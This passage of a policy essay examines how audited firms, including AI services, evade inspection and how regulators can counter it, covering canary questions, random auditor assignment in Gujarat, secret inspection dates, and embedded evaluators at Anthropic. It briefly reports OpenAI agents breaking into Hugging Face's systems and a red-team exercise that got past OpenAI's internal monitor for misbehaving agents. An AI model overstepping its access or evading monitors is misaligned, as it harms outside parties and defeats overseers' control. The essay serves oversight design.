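where *m*/*N* is the share of answers the company changed and *q* is the chance that it fails to recognise a canary.

In one experiment with data on criminal defendants, a simulated company tried to hide half the difference in how it treated two racial groups. In an ordinary audit of 1,389 cases, it had to change 39 answers. With the new method, it had to make 156 changes to a list of 2,778. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90%. For a collection of social media posts, where one group was small and the difference slight, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

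The improvement depends on how cautious the company is. The calculation assumes that the company wants at least an 80% chance of passing, or as close to that as it can get, and therefore removes more of the difference than the limit requires. A company willing to fail the audit about half the time would have to change only about 78 answers, or 2.8% of the list. This is the same share as in the ordinary audit, so the canaries would be no more likely to expose it.

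The method applies to systems that make yes-or-no decisions and answer consistently. A chatbot may give a different answer to a canary by chance, so one mismatch proves little, and the auditor would again have to compare rates over many questions. If a company turns on a filter for the whole audit, hiding the choice of questions doesn't help, and the auditor can detect the filter only by comparing the audit answers with those customers get.

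### What to do about a gap

Suppose a regulator tests 100 AI services, five of which give auditors safer answers. If the test catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of honest services, the regulator will flag about four of the five and about five of the other 95. If it fined every flagged company, more than half of the fines would be mistakes. If it first retested the flagged services with new questions, it would flag about three of the real cases again and, on average, about 0.25 honest services.

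A second test rules out most chance results but not innocent causes, since a seasonal pattern or a difference in settings will appear again. So the regulator should show the company the result and ask for an explanation that it can check against evidence such as configuration logs or maintenance records. It should keep the test questions secret if it wants to reuse them. If the explanation fails that check, the regulator can reasonably test more often, even without proof of intent.

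For air monitoring, that could mean replacing intermittent monitors with continuous ones. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, a continuous monitor costs about $22,000 a year to run, compared with $41,000 for one that uses filters. Only 193 of the 956 fine-particle sites were still intermittent in 2023, so the EPA could start with those where the gap is largest.

To penalise a company, a regulator needs evidence that it broke a rule, but not always evidence of why. If tests from ordinary accounts show that a service exceeds the permitted rate of unsafe answers, the regulator can act on that breach whatever the auditor saw. Whether it may use such evidence depends on the law. Grist's *America’s air monitors are disappearing. So is your power to expose polluters* reports that Louisiana, Ohio and Kentucky have passed laws since 2024 that stop regulators from using air data for enforcement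 unless it meets EPA-approved standards. Such laws protect companies from inaccurate sensors, but they can exclude the only measurements taken when regulators weren't watching. A sensible compromise would let regulators use uncertified data to decide where to send a certified instrument.

Many AI companies' terms restrict benchmarking, and a company may suspend an account that sends a thousand dangerous questions. The law should therefore give appointed auditors the right to test through ordinary accounts, with limits on the number of queries and on what they may do with harmful answers. If the company suspends an account during the test, the auditor should report how many questions went unanswered and not treat the answered ones as a complete sample. The auditor can check whether the suspension was an ordinary safety measure by finding out whether customers who send similar questions also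 lose their accounts.

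## Appointing auditors and keeping inspection dates secret

A secret, randomly drawn inspection date achieves little if the auditor would rather not find a problem, or if somebody warns the firm. An auditor whom the firm chooses and pays has a good reason to avoid reporting problems. Suppose a client pays its auditor $10,000 a year and would stay for five more years after a favorable report, but half of all clients leave after an unfavorable one. An honest unfavorable report then costs the auditor $25,000 on average. If the regulator discovers one false report in 20, the penalty must exceed $500,000 to make honesty more profitable. More frequent audits wouldn't help, because the same auditor would write every report.

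### Assigning auditors at random in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by a firm that they choose and pay. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an experiment that changed this arrangement in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under a new system, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

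- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, less than a full audit usually cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

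Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for smoke and dust from boilers, but repeat measurements showed that 59% of the plants exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

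The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, or about a fifth of the typical variation between readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The estimated reduction in pollution also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations.

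The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant under the new system got the whole package and there were too few plants to test the parts separately. The parts also support each other. A plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one even if a pool paid the fee, and an auditor who faced no repeat checks could take both the fee and a bribe. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that the pay helped, but something else may have changed at the same time.

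Both before and after the reform, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. This may explain some of the gap between the auditors' readings and the unannounced repeat readings. But under the old system, 73% of the auditors' smoke and dust readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. This clustering just below the limit, along with fees that often didn't cover the cost of the tests, suggests that auditors invented many of the numbers.

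A one-in-five chance of a repeat check is a serious threat to an auditor with many clients, because if the auditor invents the results of ten visits, there is an 89% chance that the engineers will repeat at least one of them. Money raised for the study funded the pool, so a regulator that copied the scheme would still have to decide who pays into it.

### Warnings at the mine gate

American mine operators can't choose their safety inspectors, who are federal employees. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 requires at least four full inspections of every underground mine each year and bans advance notice of them. Anyone who gives advance notice risks up to six months in prison and, under the Act, a fine of up to $1,000.

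On April 5, 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia. Federal investigators concluded in 2011 that the mine's operator had routinely warned crews of inspections. Guards at the gate announced the inspectors by radio, and staff on the surface telephoned the miners underground. While the inspectors travelled to the coal face, crews had time to improve the ventilation or spread rock dust, which keeps coal dust from exploding. The operator also recorded some hazards in an internal book that it didn't show inspectors.

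The investigators treated these practices as part of the root cause of the disaster. But the warnings only partly explain why the inspectors failed to prevent it, since an internal review by the Mine Safety and Health Administration found that its inspectors had also overlooked hazards and hadn't used all their powers. The mine's head of security later received a three-year sentence for lying to investigators about the warnings and trying to have records destroyed.

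At Upper Big Branch, the inspectors lost the advantage of surprise after they arrived. An inspection has to stay secret until the inspector sees what they came to see, or at least until it is too late for the firm to change it. After the disaster, federal inspectors began arriving at some mines outside normal hours and taking control of the telephones.

### Keeping the date secret

The more people who know an inspection date, the more likely it is to leak. If each person has a 2% chance of revealing it, the risk of a leak is about 10% with five people and 45% with 30. Drivers, hotels and laboratories can reveal a visit, so the regulator should book them without naming the site. AI evaluators already restrict sensitive information in a similar way. METR (2026), for example, sorts what it knows into six levels, from public to internally siloed.

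The penalty for warning a firm about an inspection has to reflect how much the warning is worth to the firm. In the 52-week example, if the fine for a breach is $300,000 and a week of compliance costs $35,000, a firm that otherwise never complies gains $265,000 from learning about one visit. It could afford a bribe far larger than a $1,000 fine for giving the warning. Raising the fine for breaches makes warnings more valuable, so the regulator should raise the penalty for warnings too.

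A regulator should also be able to prove afterwards that it followed the random draw. It could publish in advance a hash of the year's inspection dates combined with a long secret number. Without the secret number, a laptop could quickly find the dates by trying all 270,725 ways to choose four weeks out of 52. Anyone who steals the list still learns every date.

A weekly draw limits that damage. At the start of the year, the regulator publishes the hash of a long secret number. Each Monday, it uses a published formula to turn the secret number and a public one that nobody could have known earlier, such as the weekend's lottery result, into a list of firms to inspect. At the end of the year, it reveals the secret number so anyone can check it against the hash, repeat the draws and compare them with the actual visits. The regulator can't choose convenient weeks because it fixes the secret number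 before the lottery results exist. An official who leaks the secret number can reveal only that week's visits, as long as the regulator then replaces it.

This record can show that visits were skipped, but not that firms were warned about them. To look for leaks, a regulator can compare visits that many people knew about with similar visits that only one inspector knew about. If firms do much better on the widely known visits, the regulator should find out who had the dates.

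Rotating auditors makes it harder for a firm to build a relationship with one of them. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill examined nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had audited the factory before or if the factory paid for the audit. Some factories may have fixed what the auditor found last time, so leniency may not explain the whole difference.

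A rule could combine these safeguards:

> The regulator shall assign auditors at random and pay them a fixed fee from a fund to which all regulated firms contribute. A second team shall repeat one audit in five without notice. Nobody may audit the same firm for more than three years in a row, or accept paid work from it in the following year. No more than three people may know an inspection date before the day itself, and the regulator shall record who knew it and when they learned it. Nobody may announce an inspector's visit or arrival to others at the site unless the inspector asks them to. The firm is liable for warnings by its staff and contractors.

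The limit of three people won't suit an inspection that needs a large team, but most of the team can learn the destination on the way there.

### Evaluators who stay at the company

An evaluator who works at the company every day doesn't need a secret inspection date. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six-person team has office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

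METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. SecureBio and others at the lowest level do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

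Having evaluators constantly present makes strategic timing harder because the company would have to keep up its best behaviour for months, in front of people who talk to its staff. Evaluators can also observe periods that pre-release tests miss. In ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training and follow the decisions about how to build and deploy them.

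An earlier METR project at Anthropic shows some of what outsiders can learn this way. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. METR said its estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Both figures are uncertain, but a reviewer limited to released models couldn't have made METR's estimate.

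The same project also shows that giving evaluators access to evidence doesn't guarantee that the public will see it. The project's terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. He added that the project was separate from the embedded evaluation, where redaction rights are narrower.

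METR published a disagreement with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The company also knows who the embedded evaluators are, unlike people who test its service through a secret customer account. If embedded evaluators search its files on company laptops, it may be able to see what they are looking for, as Meta reportedly could with Japanese regulators. There is no sign that Anthropic uses its systems this way, but an agreement should let only a separate security team see evaluators' searches and forbid that team to share them with the people under review. Evaluators in the office also can't be sure that customers get the model and filters they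 examined, so someone still has to test the public service.

### What six people can cover

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the team is far too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects internal documents to take up most of the team's time and wants it to grow as the models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted on the same page, calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

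Small teams have found faults. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tried to get past the system OpenAI uses internally to detect misbehaving AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, as a METR employee had done at Anthropic earlier in the year. But it takes more people to establish that no serious faults remain than to find some.

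Suppose a company produces 500 safety-related documents a week and six evaluators can each read 20, or 24% in total. If a problem appears in one new document each week and the evaluators choose what to read at random, they have a 67% chance of finding it within four weeks. If the company can predict what they will read, it can keep the problem out of those documents. So even evaluators who are always present should choose some of their work at random and not tell the company in advance what they chose.

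### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic's other main embedded evaluator is the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but it thinks governments or a shared fund should pay in the long term.

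Accenture and Anthropic also do other business together. In December 2025, they announced a joint business group, for which about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Anthropic's coding tool.

On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter with minimum conditions for independence. Under those conditions, AI companies shouldn't own or govern their evaluators or have other significant commercial business with them, and an evaluator's pay shouldn't depend on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. Anthropic's own criteria are instead that evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it could probably afford to lose Anthropic as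 a client, but the managers of the joint business group might still prefer a friendly report.

METR funds the embedded work itself. It states on its website that it accepts no payment for risk assessments, although AI companies have given it access to models and free tokens, the units in which they sell model use. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR responds that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This policy removes the most direct financial pressure, but a donor who owns Anthropic shares could still have an interest in the findings, so evaluators should publish their main donors' holdings in AI companies. METR also depends on companies for access, which Anthropic gives voluntarily.

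A scheme like Gujarat's could reduce both kinds of dependence. All large AI developers could pay a levy into a fund, and a public body could assign evaluators and pay them from it. Assigning them at random would be hard while few organisations have the necessary skills, but the public body could at least prevent a company from replacing an evaluator after a bad report.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

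Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during its investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

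Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. He and Wang both feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR. Wang warned that the remaining staff would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups.

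OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described in an open letter. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi sides with the researchers but accepts that OpenAI may have been justified.

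Whichever side is right, employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. An access agreement should list what they may share without asking and name someone who can quickly settle doubtful cases. If a company wants to discipline an employee over contact with an evaluator, an independent person should review the evidence first. Companies could still punish real leaks, but evaluators would learn if a source had lost their job.

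In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to expand outside evaluators' access. The company said in its October statement that it was finalising contracts, and the pilot with four firms, including Goodfire, followed in November. OpenAI had therefore begun to keep its promise by December, but a pilot is easier to end than a legal duty. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised independent evaluation when they signed the White House accord, but the accord alone doesn't give evaluators the access an employee has. Accenture also plans to do similar work for other AI developers.

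### Residents in banks and nuclear plants

Anthropic compares its arrangement to American bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks. But those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't make them leave. Their teams are also far larger than METR's. In 2012, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase.

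Even so, they didn't prevent the bank from losing more than $6 billion on derivatives that year, mostly through traders in London. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information and the examiners had failed to follow up on reports that the traders had repeatedly exceeded their risk limits. The examiners already had access to those reports, although a larger team might have noticed the problem sooner.

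Banks pay fees to the Comptroller's office, which pays the examiners, so a bank can't cut an examiner's salary after a critical report. But a bank can sometimes choose a different regulator. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from the Comptroller to another federal supervisor, which critics considered more lenient. Pooling the fees therefore works best if firms can't choose between pools.

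Nuclear plants also have resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, usually at least two per site. The commission's regulations require plants to give them the same access as regular employees. Staff may not announce an inspector's arrival or presence unless the inspector asks them to. The guards at Upper Big Branch would have broken this rule whenever they radioed that an inspector had arrived.

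Resident inspectors can still miss slow changes in places they rarely see. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had probably gone on for years while inspectors were stationed at the plant.

Another risk is that residents come to share the firm's view. They see the firm's staff every day and need their help to understand complicated systems. In 2009, David Beim of Columbia University examined the New York Federal Reserve's supervision of banks before the financial crisis. In a confidential report, he described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and were reluctant to voice their concerns.

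Rotation reduces this risk, but new residents have to learn how the firm works. The nuclear regulator has limited inspectors to seven years at one plant, and the Comptroller's office rotates the lead examiner of a large bank after five. AI companies change much faster, so a shorter period may be enough. If METR replaced two of its six evaluators each year, nobody would stay longer than three years, and four experienced people would remain to train the newcomers. Outsiders who don't know the staff could also repeat a random fifth of the residents' reviews without notice, as the engineers did in Gujarat.
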